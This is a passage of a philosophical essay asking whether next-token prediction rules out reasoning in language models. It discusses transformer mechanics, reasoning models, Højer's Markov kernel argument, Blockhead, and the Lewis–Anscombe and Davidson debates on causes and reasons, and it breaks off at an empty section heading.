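# Does a mechanistic account of a language model's outputs undercut the claim that it reasons?

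## What is the argument that next-token prediction rules out reasoning?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly calculating which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Since 2024, many chatbots have written out long passages that look like reasoning before giving an answer, and researchers and philosophers disagree about whether any reasoning takes place. One popular argument against it is based on how the text is produced. Engineers know that the program generates the text by computing probabilities for the next word. Its proponents conclude that reasoning plays no part in the process and that the passages only look like thought.

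The argument from the mechanism assumes that, at least for language models, causal explanations compete with rational ones. A causal explanation of a thought cites the events and states that produced it, while a rational explanation cites the considerations on which the thinker based it. For example, if someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained overnight, the wet grass is their reason, but the conclusion also has causes in their eyes and brain. Philosophers have long argued over whether the two kinds of explanation compete.

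### How a language model produces text

The unit a language model reads and writes is the token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next place. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey for philosophers, write this as

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

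which reads "the probability of the i-th token, given all the tokens before it". After "To be or not to", a model may give its highest probability to "be".

One pass through the model yields one such set of probabilities. To produce text, software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways of picking. The software can always take the most likely token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same question can get different answers. The model processes its own earlier output the same way as the prompt. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) illustrates this with the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat". If "sat" is the most likely token after "The cat", and the software always takes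 the most likely token, both prompts lead to exactly the same text.

A neural network, nearly always a transformer, computes the probabilities. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each layer, attention updates every token's vector with information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". By the last layer, the vectors contain enough information about the context to determine the probabilities for the next token. The network's weights are numbers set during training that stay the same across inputs, while its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input. Questions about what happens inside a model as it answers are mostly about activations.

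In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 0.7 if the model gave that token 50% and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it further, first on example prompts with good responses and then on human rankings of its answers.

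"Next-token prediction" refers to both a training task and a way of generating text. Later training replaces the task with others, but the model still generates text one token at a time.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the prompt contained worked examples, or just asked the model to "think step by step". Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* calls the technique half discovered and half devised. The text a model writes before its answer, usually as reasoning steps, is called its chain of thought. Writing it helps partly because a single pass through a transformer can do only so many steps in sequence, and each token the model writes feeds into the next pass. Millière and Buckner point out that this lets a model solve multi-step problems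 that no single pass could solve.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write a long chain of thought before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe the training procedure in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, using DeepSeek's R1 as their example. The model gets a problem with a checkable answer and writes intermediate text followed by a solution. An external program checks the solution, and training then adjusts the weights to make sequences with correct solutions more likely and those with wrong solutions less likely. The program checks only the solution, so nothing in this procedure guarantees that the intermediate steps are sound.

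*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that some researchers think reasoning models are no longer just next-token predictors, while others doubt that the new training these models receive differs much from standard optimisation.

In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The result is not in dispute, but researchers disagree about what produced it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State University group behind the paper on R1's training, told the magazine that "we are in wondrous times", but he thinks the model does something closer to retrieval.

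Outsiders can rarely read a reasoning model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep theirs private, and OpenAI has sometimes shown users a cleaned-up summary instead. But DeepSeek publishes R1's in full.

### Looking inside

A model's owner can inspect every weight and activation, but there are billions of them, and on their own they explain very little. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal computations cause a network's outputs. Researchers typically look for circuits, which are parts of the network that cause a particular behaviour.

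Researchers usually first check whether information is present in a model's activations. The model may not use that information, so they then change an internal state and observe what happens downstream. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. After "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun is singular. When researchers erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activations, the model got worse at matching verbs to subjects, showing that it had been using that information.

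### The argument in numbered form

Hussain, Mata and Wulff write in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people often label language models "*just* next-token predictors" and conclude that they fall short of genuine cognition. Describing the mechanism does not by itself show that models do not reason. That conclusion needs an argument, something like the following.

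1. Next-token computation produces every output of a language model, its chain of thought included.
2. That computation gives a complete causal explanation of the output.
3. If an output has a complete causal explanation of this kind, reasons do not explain it.
4. A system reasons only if reasons explain at least some of its outputs.

Therefore a language model does not reason.

We can call this argument the dismissal. Premises 1 to 3 imply that reasons explain none of a model's outputs, and the conclusion follows from that and premise 4. The argument is therefore valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

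The first two premises are about the models. Premise 1 describes how a model produces text, and premise 2 adds that this explanation is complete. Together they depend on whether "it predicts the next token" fully describes what a model does. What researchers could establish by looking inside a model is also relevant, because a circuit is a causal explanation too, and a far more detailed one than "it predicts the next token".

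Premise 3 is purely philosophical. It rests on a principle of explanatory exclusion, on which one complete explanation of an event leaves no room for a second, independent one. We can test it by asking whether the same thought can have both a cause and a reason, what is left for reasons to explain if the mechanism suffices, and when a causal explanation shows that a stated reason was not the real one. The words "of this kind" have a wide and a narrow reading. On the wide reading, any complete causal explanation rules out reasons, whatever the thinker is made of. On the narrow reading, only certain mechanisms do, including next-token computation, and a defender must explain what is special about them.

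Premise 4 depends on what makes a step in thought an inference. Millière and Buckner describe a range of accounts. Demanding accounts require the reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion. More permissive accounts require only the right kind of computation, such as a procedure that works the same way whatever its inputs are about. Whether models meet a permissive standard is an empirical question. It depends on whether they work out answers or match remembered patterns, and on whether the written chain of thought produces the answer.

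### Three versions in print

Authors who doubt that models reason seldom state all four premises. They start from different facts about the models, so a reply to one version of the argument can leave another unanswered.

Some proponents begin with the training objective. Højer grants that attention and chains of thought widen the range of what a model can compute, but argues that the model is still only "optimizing a loss-function that yields the most likely next token". Such training rewards matching the statistics of the data and gives no separate reward for logical consistency. A reasoner should give the same answer when a problem is reworded without changing its logic, but nothing in the objective enforces this. Where a model does behave consistently, Højer attributes that to regularities in the training text. The paper supports this view by describing the model mathematically as a Markov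 process, in which the next step depends only on the current state. This version of the argument mainly supports premise 2, because it claims that the objective and the data fully explain the model's outputs.

Floridi and colleagues base their argument on the kind of computation a model performs when it answers. Models, they write, "generate text based on learned associations rather than performing abductive inferences". Abduction is inference from an effect to a likely cause. A person who sees smoke infers that there is a fire in the world, whereas a model, on their account, predicts the word "fire" because the two words so often occur together as cause and effect. They explain longer outputs in the same way. Asked why a car will not start on a cold morning, a model may list a weak battery and thickened oil, then name the battery as the likelier cause. They attribute even that last step,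 which looks like weighing hypotheses, to a conversational habit in the training data. On their account, "Let's think step by step" likewise triggers a style of output that accompanies correct solutions in human writing. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, argue similarly but more briefly that these are "probabilistic automation systems", with limitations that make them "fundamentally different from human cognition". The argument here depends mostly on the narrow reading of premise 3, in which statistical association is supposed to be the sort of cause that excludes reasons.

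The remaining version of the argument concerns the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek's researchers had drawn attention to moments when R1 wrote "aha" mid-problem. A person who says "aha" may be reporting a sudden change of mind. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that reading R1's "aha" this way is unwarranted "for models which do not have any such internal state", since the next pass through the network differs from the previous one only in having one more token to process. They also cite experiments in which models reached right answers through invalid steps. Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that, given how these models learn, describing one's reasoning step by step is much harder than guessing the solution, so it would be odd for a model to do the harder thing first. Kambhampati compares the intermediate text to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory, where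 the words barely matter.

The argument here is that the stated reasons did not produce the answer, which requires no general principle about causes and reasons. It is also too weak to support the dismissal on its own. Kambhampati and colleagues say explicitly that their main argument is not about whether the text exhibits "human-like reasoning" but about whether it leads to the solution in a way that a reader could follow logically. To conclude that the model does not reason, one has to add the premise that it was not reasoning anywhere else, for instance in activations that never surface as text.

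### "Does not reason" and "nobody has shown that it does"

Much sceptical writing claims only that nobody has yet produced good evidence of reasoning, which is a weaker claim than that next-token prediction rules it out. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) advises against relying on chains of thought to monitor safety-critical systems until there is more than circumstantial evidence that the chains correspond to the model's internal computations. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise object that there is "little concrete supporting evidence" for calling this text "thinking".

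The two claims are easy to confuse. The abstract of Højer's paper makes the dismissal when it contrasts "statistical pattern matchers" with "genuine reasoners". A later passage says that it is not known whether language models can enforce any logical structure even in principle, and that recent evidence points the other way. That claim is about the current evidence, so new evidence could change it. Experiments have much less bearing on the dismissal. If premises 3 and 4 are true, finding an intricate circuit inside a model only adds detail to the causal explanation and doesn't change the conclusion.

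The weaker claim rests on a separate argument about the burden of proof. Quanta Magazine traces it to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 complained that colleagues who named a piece of their program "UNDERSTAND" were assuming what they had to show. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. A sceptic who takes this view can accept that a thought may have both a cause and a reason, and reject premise 3, but still want evidence that a given model's outputs have reasons behind them.

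## Is "it predicts the next token" a full description of what the model does?

Premise 2 of the dismissal is that next-token computation gives a complete causal explanation of a model's output. Few people would dispute this if it means the whole computation, including every multiplication in every layer. But sceptics usually offer a much shorter description, "it predicts the next token", sometimes with a mention of the training data, and assume that it covers everything relevant to whether the model reasons.

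### The redescription fallacy

According to Millière and Buckner, people often infer that a model only predicts tokens, and therefore cannot reason, because pretraining teaches it to predict tokens. They call this the redescription fallacy. In an earlier survey, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they compared it to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings. An argument of this form needs separate evidence that a system fitting the description lacks the capacity in question. Sometimes there is such evidence. For example, complexity theorists have proved limits on what transformers can compute, whatever text they are trained on.

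Millière and Buckner attribute the fallacy to two mistakes, including forgetting that training continues after pretraining. Training like R1's rewards correct solutions, so the model's probabilities also reflect which continuations earned a reward and no longer estimate how an internet document would continue. Højer mentions this later training but bases the formal argument only on the pretraining objective. The paper's claim that a model optimises for the most likely next token given a corpus does not fit a reasoning model.

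In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) draw the stronger conclusion that later training changes what the model is. They take a thing's function to be what its makers designed it to do, which can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy when the manufacturer added colours and moulds after children started playing with it. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but on this account it is still a water displacer, because the company has largely kept the formula it developed for that purpose. Developers optimise language models for answering questions and giving advice, so Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that the models' function has changed, as Play-Doh's did.

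Floridi and colleagues reply that GPT-5.1 writes hidden tokens as a scratchpad before it responds, but generates those tokens by the same mechanism as any others. They are right, and this is consistent with the Play-Doh argument, because a thing can change its function while its material stays much the same. Later training makes "prediction" a poor name for what developers now optimise models to do, but it leaves open how the models do it.

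The other mistake is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. This is a mistake even for a model that has only been pretrained. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), compares it to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but does not explain why the river has the drainage system it has. Grzankowski and colleagues ask why a model trained on baseball can name the pitchers of no-hitters in the 1970s but cannot explain how to whisk an egg, while a model trained on baking advice can do the reverse. Both models predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain the difference.

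They also ask why a sceptic would stop at token prediction rather than say that a language model only multiplies numbers and has nothing to do with words. Hardly anyone says this, because the training objective gives us a good reason to call the numbers predictions about words. But if facts about training justify describing the arithmetic as prediction, a sceptic needs some reason for refusing to describe it in any richer terms.

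A sceptic has a good reply to the baseball example, which is that the training data explains the difference. The best version of the argument therefore appeals to both the objective and the data.

### Højer's Markov kernel argument

Højer's paper contains such a version. It treats a language model as a function, κ, which takes a context x (the tokens so far, up to some maximum length) and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Mathematicians call this kind of function a Markov kernel. In a language model the kernel is implicit, because the model uses its weights to compute the probabilities for each context as it comes up, rather than storing a list of contexts with their probabilities.

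Højer surveys definitions of reasoning and finds that most come down to thinking about something logically and systematically. The paper then asks what logical and systematic behaviour would look like in κ. Part of the answer is a measure of consistency under rewording. If t rewords the context without changing its logic, a consistent model satisfies

TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

where κ(· | x) is the full set of probabilities after x, and TV is the total variation distance: half the sum of the differences in probability, token by token, ignoring sign. It is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Suppose a model gives "85" a probability of 98% after "47+38=" and gives "75" the other 2%, but after "38+47=" the figures are 90% and 10%. The distance is 0.08, so the model's ε is at least 0.08.

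A program that answered "85" to everything would have an ε of zero, so a low ε is not enough. Højer's other measure concerns rules of inference, such as modus ponens (from "if A then B" and "A", conclude "B"). Whenever y follows from x by the rule, the model should satisfy

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

If a model is given "If the lamp is on, the room is lit. The lamp is on. So the room is" and assigns "lit" a probability of 97%, its δ is at least 0.03.

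Pretraining does not directly optimise for a low ε or a low δ, so Højer attributes low values to the data and concludes that regularities in a kernel are not reasoning. The paper suggests that researchers say "inference" instead of "reasoning", in the statistical sense of generalising from sample data.

The strongest version of the argument is that nothing in the training objective guarantees logical consistency. This is correct, and a simple example suggests that the objective can work against consistency. Suppose that in the training text "85" comes after "47+38=" 95% of the time and "75" comes after it the other 5%, because some people forget to carry. The average loss on that token is lowest, at about 0.20, for a model that assigns the two answers probabilities of exactly 95% and 5%. Assigning 99.9% to "85" and 0.1% to "75" raises the loss to about 0.35. Pretraining therefore pushes a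 model towards making people's mistakes as often as people make them. Rewarding correct solutions, as in R1's training, pushes the other way, though only for the final answer.

However, a model may have a property that its training did not guarantee. People are not perfectly consistent either. Højer takes the idea of invariance from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists best known for showing how often people's choices violate it.

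It also does not follow from "the model is a kernel" that "the model does not reason". Any program that reads a limited amount of text and returns probabilities for the next token is a Markov kernel. That includes a theorem prover that applies explicit rules of logic and gives the next token of a valid proof a probability of 1. Its outputs would be perfectly regular because it was following logical rules. Regularities in a kernel are thus compatible with a logical procedure behind them.

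Højer anticipates the objection that a transformer is far more complicated than a simple Markov model, and replies with a precedent. Researchers trained neural networks to represent words as vectors, and others later proved that these networks were approximating a standard operation on a matrix of word co-occurrence statistics. An elaborate network can therefore turn out to be doing something simple. But the paper has no comparable result for a large language model. Such a result would be much better evidence for Højer's conclusion than the kernel is, because it would concern how the model gets from context to probabilities.

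### Two ways to add 47 and 38

Two programs could add two whole numbers from 0 to 99 in different ways. One looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. The other adds the digits from right to left and carries. For 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5 and carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, which gives 85. If every number is a single token, both programs give "85" a probability of 1 after "47+38=", and they also agree on the other 9,999 sums.

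The two programs have the same kernel on these sums, with the same ε and δ. They also have the same loss on any training text made up of such sums, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities. Two models could therefore train on the same data with the same objective, reach exactly the same loss and still use different procedures, so knowing the objective and the data is not enough to tell which procedure a model uses.

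The difference matters when we change something inside the programs. If we overwrite the table's entry for 47 + 38, only that answer goes wrong. If we make the carrying program treat 7 + 8 and 8 + 7 as 14, 396 of the 10,000 answers go wrong, because the error affects every sum in which a 7 and an 8 share a column. The carrying program also has a carry that we can change, which the table lacks. Setting it to 0 partway through 47 + 38 changes the answer from 85 to 75.

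The kernel description distinguishes the programs because the table has no entry for "147+38=". But a table of a million sums would cover every pair of numbers up to 999. Højer's contexts have a maximum length, so for any procedure there is some table, however enormous, that gives the same probabilities in every context.

Whether carrying digits counts as reasoning depends on what an inference requires, which none of this settles. But if it matters at all how a system gets its answers, the kernel leaves out something relevant.

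The neuroscientist David Marr introduced a standard vocabulary for this distinction in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of the book *Vision* (1982). Marr thought that we need to describe an information-processing system at three levels. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes, illustrates them with a cash register:

- The computational level is the problem the system solves. For the cash register this is addition, with its general laws, such as that the order of the numbers makes no difference.
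- The algorithmic level is the procedure and the representations it uses, such as adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9.
- The implementation level is the physical realisation, in this case wires and transistors.

The table and the carrying program solve the same problem with different algorithms. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) places next-token prediction at the computational level. Kelly does too, and adds that the implementation is also well understood, since engineers know how transformers work and what hardware they run on. Researchers mostly lack an account of the algorithm, and calling it "pattern matching" explains almost nothing about it.

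Millière and Buckner describe what is needed to show that a network implements a particular algorithm. Its internal states must correspond to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable. For addition, a researcher would look for something in the activations that acts as the carry, set it to 0 and see whether the network's answer changes from 85 to 75. In practice the correspondence is usually only approximate, and some networks turn out to use a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single procedure.

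### Blockhead

A sceptic may accept all this and suspect that language models are more like the table. The extreme case is a machine that philosophers now call Blockhead. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour, provided at least one party's replies are sensible. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin like the current one, picks one at random and types its next line. It could converse for an hour on any subject, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

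Real models cannot be complete tables of this kind, because the tables would be too large. Block assumed roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences and 100 sentences per hour, which gave him 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. (He needed the machine only to be logically possible.) Højer's kernel would be just as unmanageable if someone wrote it out in full. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible contexts of only 100 tokens. Language models have 10¹⁰ to 10¹² trainable parameters, according to Millière and Buckner's 2024 survey, so they have to compute their probabilities from something far more compact. Millière and Buckner also cite experiments in which models produced text that was absent from their training data, and others which found that models have a limited capacity to memorise.

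This rules out only a complete table. A table of ten thousand sums, for example, would fit easily into a model's weights. A model could also memorise many examples and fill in the cases between them, which Millière and Buckner treat as the more sophisticated sceptical position. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

McDermott (2013) disputes Block's verdict on the machine in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. He considers a table that nobody wrote by hand. If cognitive scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, a routine procedure for making programs faster could, in principle, convert it into a table of its own responses. McDermott argues that we should credit this table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program. If he is right, finding that a language model looks up its answers would not settle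 whether it reasons.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to Block on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. If behaviour is all that counts, how a model generates text is irrelevant to whether it reasons, so "it predicts the next token" can't show that it doesn't. If Block is right that the processing counts, a sceptic has to describe that processing in more detail than "it predicts the next token".

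### Brains as predictors

We can describe people in equally deflating terms. Millière and Buckner note that one could call brain activity a collection of neural firings and conclude, absurdly, that brains do not think. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* takes the comparison further using predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections to reduce the error. A child may learn to add partly because adding is the best way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but that doesn't mean the child is only predicting and not adding.

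The essay makes a similar point about evolution, which shaped human brains by selecting for survival and reproduction. People doing a sum are rarely thinking about either. This comparison would hold even if predictive coding were wrong about the brain.

These parallels are a good reply to anyone who argues that a system cannot reason because it is only a predictor, or only a lot of multiplication, since the same argument would show that people cannot reason. But they are not evidence that language models do reason. A weather-forecasting program is also a predictor, and hardly anyone thinks it reasons. We have other grounds for believing that people reason, and a sceptic can accept those while asking for comparable grounds for models. The essay also accepts that the algorithms in brains and models will differ, and that some of the differences might be important.

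A defender of the dismissal can still read premise 2 literally, taking the explanation to be the whole computation rather than a short description of it. This version is hard to deny, because a model that carries digits does so by multiplying numbers, and the multiplications cause its answer. But it no longer suggests that the model is merely matching patterns, since it is true both of a model that carries digits and of one that looks up the answer. A complete account of the neurons in someone's head would presumably explain their answer just as fully. The argument therefore needs premise 3 to rule out reasons, and a defender who believes that people reason must find a way to rule them out only for models.

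## Can the same thought have both a cause and a reason?

On the wide reading of premise 3, reasons never explain a thought that has a complete causal explanation, whatever kind of thing the thinker is. Philosophers argued about this claim as it applies to people long before language models existed. The best-known exchange began in Oxford in 1947.

### Lewis's argument against naturalism

In the third chapter of *Miracles* (1947), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis argues against naturalism, the view that nothing exists except nature. If naturalism is true, a thought is an event in nature, and earlier natural events fully explain it. Lewis held that a thought cannot be valid if we can explain it completely "as the result of irrational causes" (quoted in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, Smilde's 2011 comparison of the book's two editions).

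We often apply something like this rule to each other. Suppose a man says the dog next door is dangerous, and we learn that he has been terrified of all dogs since one bit him at age four. We stop treating his opinion as evidence about this dog, because he would hold it whatever the dog was like.

Lewis applied the rule to every thought. If naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain all our thoughts, so none of them is valid, including the reasoning that leads people to accept naturalism. Such a theory, he wrote, would be "a proof that there are no such things as proofs". Because he assumed that some of our thoughts are valid, he concluded that there must be something more than nature.

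Lewis's rule is very close to premise 3 on the wide reading, but his argument runs in the opposite direction from the dismissal. He started from the fact that people reason and concluded that natural causes do not fully explain their thoughts. The dismissal's premise is that computation fully explains a model's outputs, and its conclusion is that the model does not reason.

### Anscombe's reply

On 2 February 1948, Elizabeth Anscombe, a young philosopher who had studied with Ludwig Wittgenstein, read a reply to C. S. Lewis at Oxford's Socratic Club, where Lewis was president. She thought people had no sufficiently good reason to hold naturalism, but she told Lewis that a naturalist "cannot be refuted as you try to refute him". *Distinguishing two theses in Anscombe's reply to C. S. Lewis* (2021) quotes these words from the end of her paper.

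Her first objection was that Lewis had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. An irrational cause, such as a phobia or wishful thinking, is one that we know tends to produce unreasonable beliefs. The firing of neurons is merely non-rational, since it is involved in good thinking as much as in bad. *C.S. Lewis's Argument against Naturalism, part 5* (2013) points out in her defence that we know particular causes are unreliable only because we have observed them leading people into error. We have no such evidence against neurons in general, because the sensible beliefs with which we compare a phobic person's involve neurons too.

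Anscombe also asked what Lewis meant by "valid". We normally explain the word by contrasting arguments whose conclusions follow from their premises with those whose conclusions do not. A naturalist can draw this contrast as well as anyone else. Lewis conceded both points in a short note published with her paper.

Her third objection, which matters most for premise 3, is that words like "why", "because" and "explanation" have several uses. We can explain why someone believes that it rained overnight by saying "because the grass is wet" or "because light from the lawn set off certain activity in their visual cortex". These explanations answer different questions, and an explanation is full only relative to a question. A neuroscientist could therefore give a full account of the activity in someone's brain without addressing whether wet grass is good evidence of rain.

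Anscombe thought Lewis had assumed that "'the explanation' is everywhere the same one definite requirement", so that once somebody meets it, nothing is left to explain. Reppert (1998) quotes this remark in *The Argument from Reason*. Although he defends a version of Lewis's argument, he accepts her general point that one thing can have several explanations. A soda can may be on a bookshelf because he put it there yesterday, because he wanted it recycled, because of gravity, and because it is a cylinder and not a sphere.

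Anscombe concluded that if someone has good reasons for a belief, and they are genuinely that person's reasons, the thought is rational "whatever causal statements we make about him". If she is right, premise 3 is false on the wide reading.

### Lewis's second attempt

Lewis rewrote most of the chapter for a new edition in 1960, removing the word "irrational" and basing the new argument on two senses of "because". Philosophy Now's *Reason as a Universal Constant* quotes his example. In "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday", "because" introduces a cause. In "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet", it introduces a ground, since his staying in bed is evidence of his illness rather than its cause.

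Anscombe had urged Lewis to distinguish a belief's grounds from its causes. She held that the two do not compete, so causal explanations are no threat to naturalism. Lewis used the distinction to reach the opposite conclusion. He replied that a belief is an event, and that someone can have an excellent ground for a belief without ever forming it, so having the ground does not explain why the belief occurs. He thought that in genuine inference the act of knowing must be determined by "the truth it knows", and that nature as naturalists describe it cannot include such an event.

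Lewis compared this to hearing. According to *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013), he argued that a ringing in the ears is not hearing if we can fully explain it by "causes other than a noise in the outer world", such as a bad cold. Likewise, a belief is not knowledge if we can fully explain it without mentioning what the person is supposed to know.

The comparison helps the naturalist at least as much as it helps Lewis. When someone hears a bell, a complete physical explanation runs from the bell through the air and the eardrum to the brain. They still hear the bell, because it is among the causes. In tinnitus, no outside noise is among the causes. By analogy, a complete causal explanation of a belief would rule out reasoning only if the person's grounds were not among the causes.

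However, the fact that a conclusion follows from its premises cannot physically move anything, the way a bell moves the air. The naturalist has to explain how a logical or evidential relation can play any part in causing a thought.

Anscombe came to think this was a real problem. In 1981 she said that Lewis's revised chapter was an improvement and showed that he recognised the depth of the question. She still criticised much of the chapter, including his failure to explore his idea of an act of knowing determined only by the thing known. But she admitted, in a passage Smilde quotes, that nobody had yet explained "the connection between grounds and the actual occurrence of the belief".

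Anscombe returned to the chapter in a 1985 talk. According to Gregory Bassham's summary, which *Anscombe's commentary on her exchange with Lewis* (2017) reproduces, she compared a causally determined belief to a printed book. The machinery of the press determines every word on the page, but nobody thinks this casts doubt on whether the contents are true or well argued.

The printing press analogy shows that a mechanical origin does not discredit a text. But the reasoning in the text was done by its author, not by the press. A sceptic about language models can accept everything Anscombe draws from the example and still say that the model is like the press, and that the people who wrote its training data did the reasoning. To answer this sceptic, we need to know what makes a reason the thinker's own.

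### Having a reason and acting for it

Reppert presses this point against Anscombe in a blog post, *Anscombe's concession to Lewis* (2007). Anscombe's conclusion applies only to reasons that are "genuinely his reasons", and Reppert argues that calling them this already makes a claim about what produces and sustains the belief. A mother may know of an excellent alibi for her son, yet believe he is innocent only because she could not bear the alternative. The alibi is a good reason, but it is not why she believes him. So at least some causal statements do matter in deciding whether a reason is genuinely someone's own.

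The philosopher Donald Davidson had made the same kind of point about actions in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). At the time, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, credits Davidson's essay with demolishing that consensus.

Davidson analysed a reason for acting as a pair of mental states. One is a favourable attitude, such as a desire, towards actions of some kind, and the other is a belief that this action is of that kind. For example, someone who flips a switch may want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will do it. The pair shows what the person found attractive about the action.

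A reason can make sense of an action without explaining it, because a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without that being why they did it. In one of Davidson's examples, someone who poisons Charles wants both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the poisoning, and the poisoner may be mistaken about which one was behind it. Davidson's answer was that the motive that explains the poisoning is the one that caused it.

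Davidson argued for this partly by elimination. His opponents, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, said that giving a reason explains an action by placing it in a familiar pattern. A. I. Melden gave the example of a driver raising an arm to signal a turn. Once we know that the driver is approaching a turn and knows the rules of the road, we can see the raised arm as a signal. Davidson accepted that reasons redescribe actions in this way. But the pattern shows only that the driver had a reason to raise an arm, not that the driver raised it for that reason rather than, say, to wave to a friend.

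Davidson was writing about action, but the distinction applies equally to belief. It also gives a naturalist the start of an answer to Anscombe's open question. Grounds affect what people believe when people recognise them, and recognising something is an event that can have effects.

### One event under two descriptions

If reasons are causes, one might expect to find laws connecting them with actions, but no one has found any that would support precise predictions. Davidson replied that the relevant laws describe the same events in quite different terms. For example, if a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, it would be silly to look for a law connecting page-5 events with page-13 events.

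Likewise, he thought, the laws behind our actions may be laws of neurology, chemistry or physics that contain no terms for desires or beliefs. A neurologist and a friend who explains our action by our reasons may then be citing the same events. On this account, the physical causal explanation can be complete and the explanation by reasons can still be true. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objected, in a passage that Reppert quotes, that having a mental description then seems to make no difference to what an event causes.

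### The climber and the hypnotist

Ten years later Davidson published a case showing that causation by a reason is not enough. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This want and this belief unnerve him so badly that his grip loosens. He has a reason to let go, and having that reason causes him to let go, but he does not let go for that reason or even intentionally.

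Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Sometimes the chain goes wrong outside the agent. In a case Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone he means to kill and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. David Armstrong suggested that an intended result must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned that it would. This condition excludes the pig case, because the killer expected the bullet to kill his victim. It does not obviously exclude the climber's case, where the chain goes wrong between his reasons and the movement of his hand. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", and despaired of spelling out what that way was.

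Brewer (1995) extends the problem from action to belief in *Mental Causation*. A woman knows that there are five boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that her next belief, whatever it is, will make her believe that there are twelve children in the room. She then sees that there are seven girls, and comes to believe that there are twelve children. Her belief is true, she has excellent reasons for it, and those reasons caused it. But she has not worked anything out. She would still have believed that there were twelve children if she had seen nine girls.

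One repair is to require that the conclusion would have been different if the reasons had been different. A calculator meets that requirement. Brewer thinks the requirement is still too weak. He imagines a benevolent hypnotist who always installs the correct total, and argues that the woman's beliefs would then be a series of reliable hunches, since she would have no idea why she was right. On his view, she reasons only if she has some grasp of why the conclusion is correct and that grasp helps explain why she draws it. Other accounts of inference are less demanding.

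Speaks (2004), in course notes on "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", mentions a modest response to the climber example that compares action with perception. We can say that seeing a tree requires the tree to cause the experience in the right way, and leave it to scientists to find out how eyes work. Perhaps philosophers can also leave it to scientists to find out the right way for a reason to cause an action. But Speaks also asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents' was. This complaint has some force, because Davidson's main charge against them was that they had not explained the word.

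### Reasons without causes

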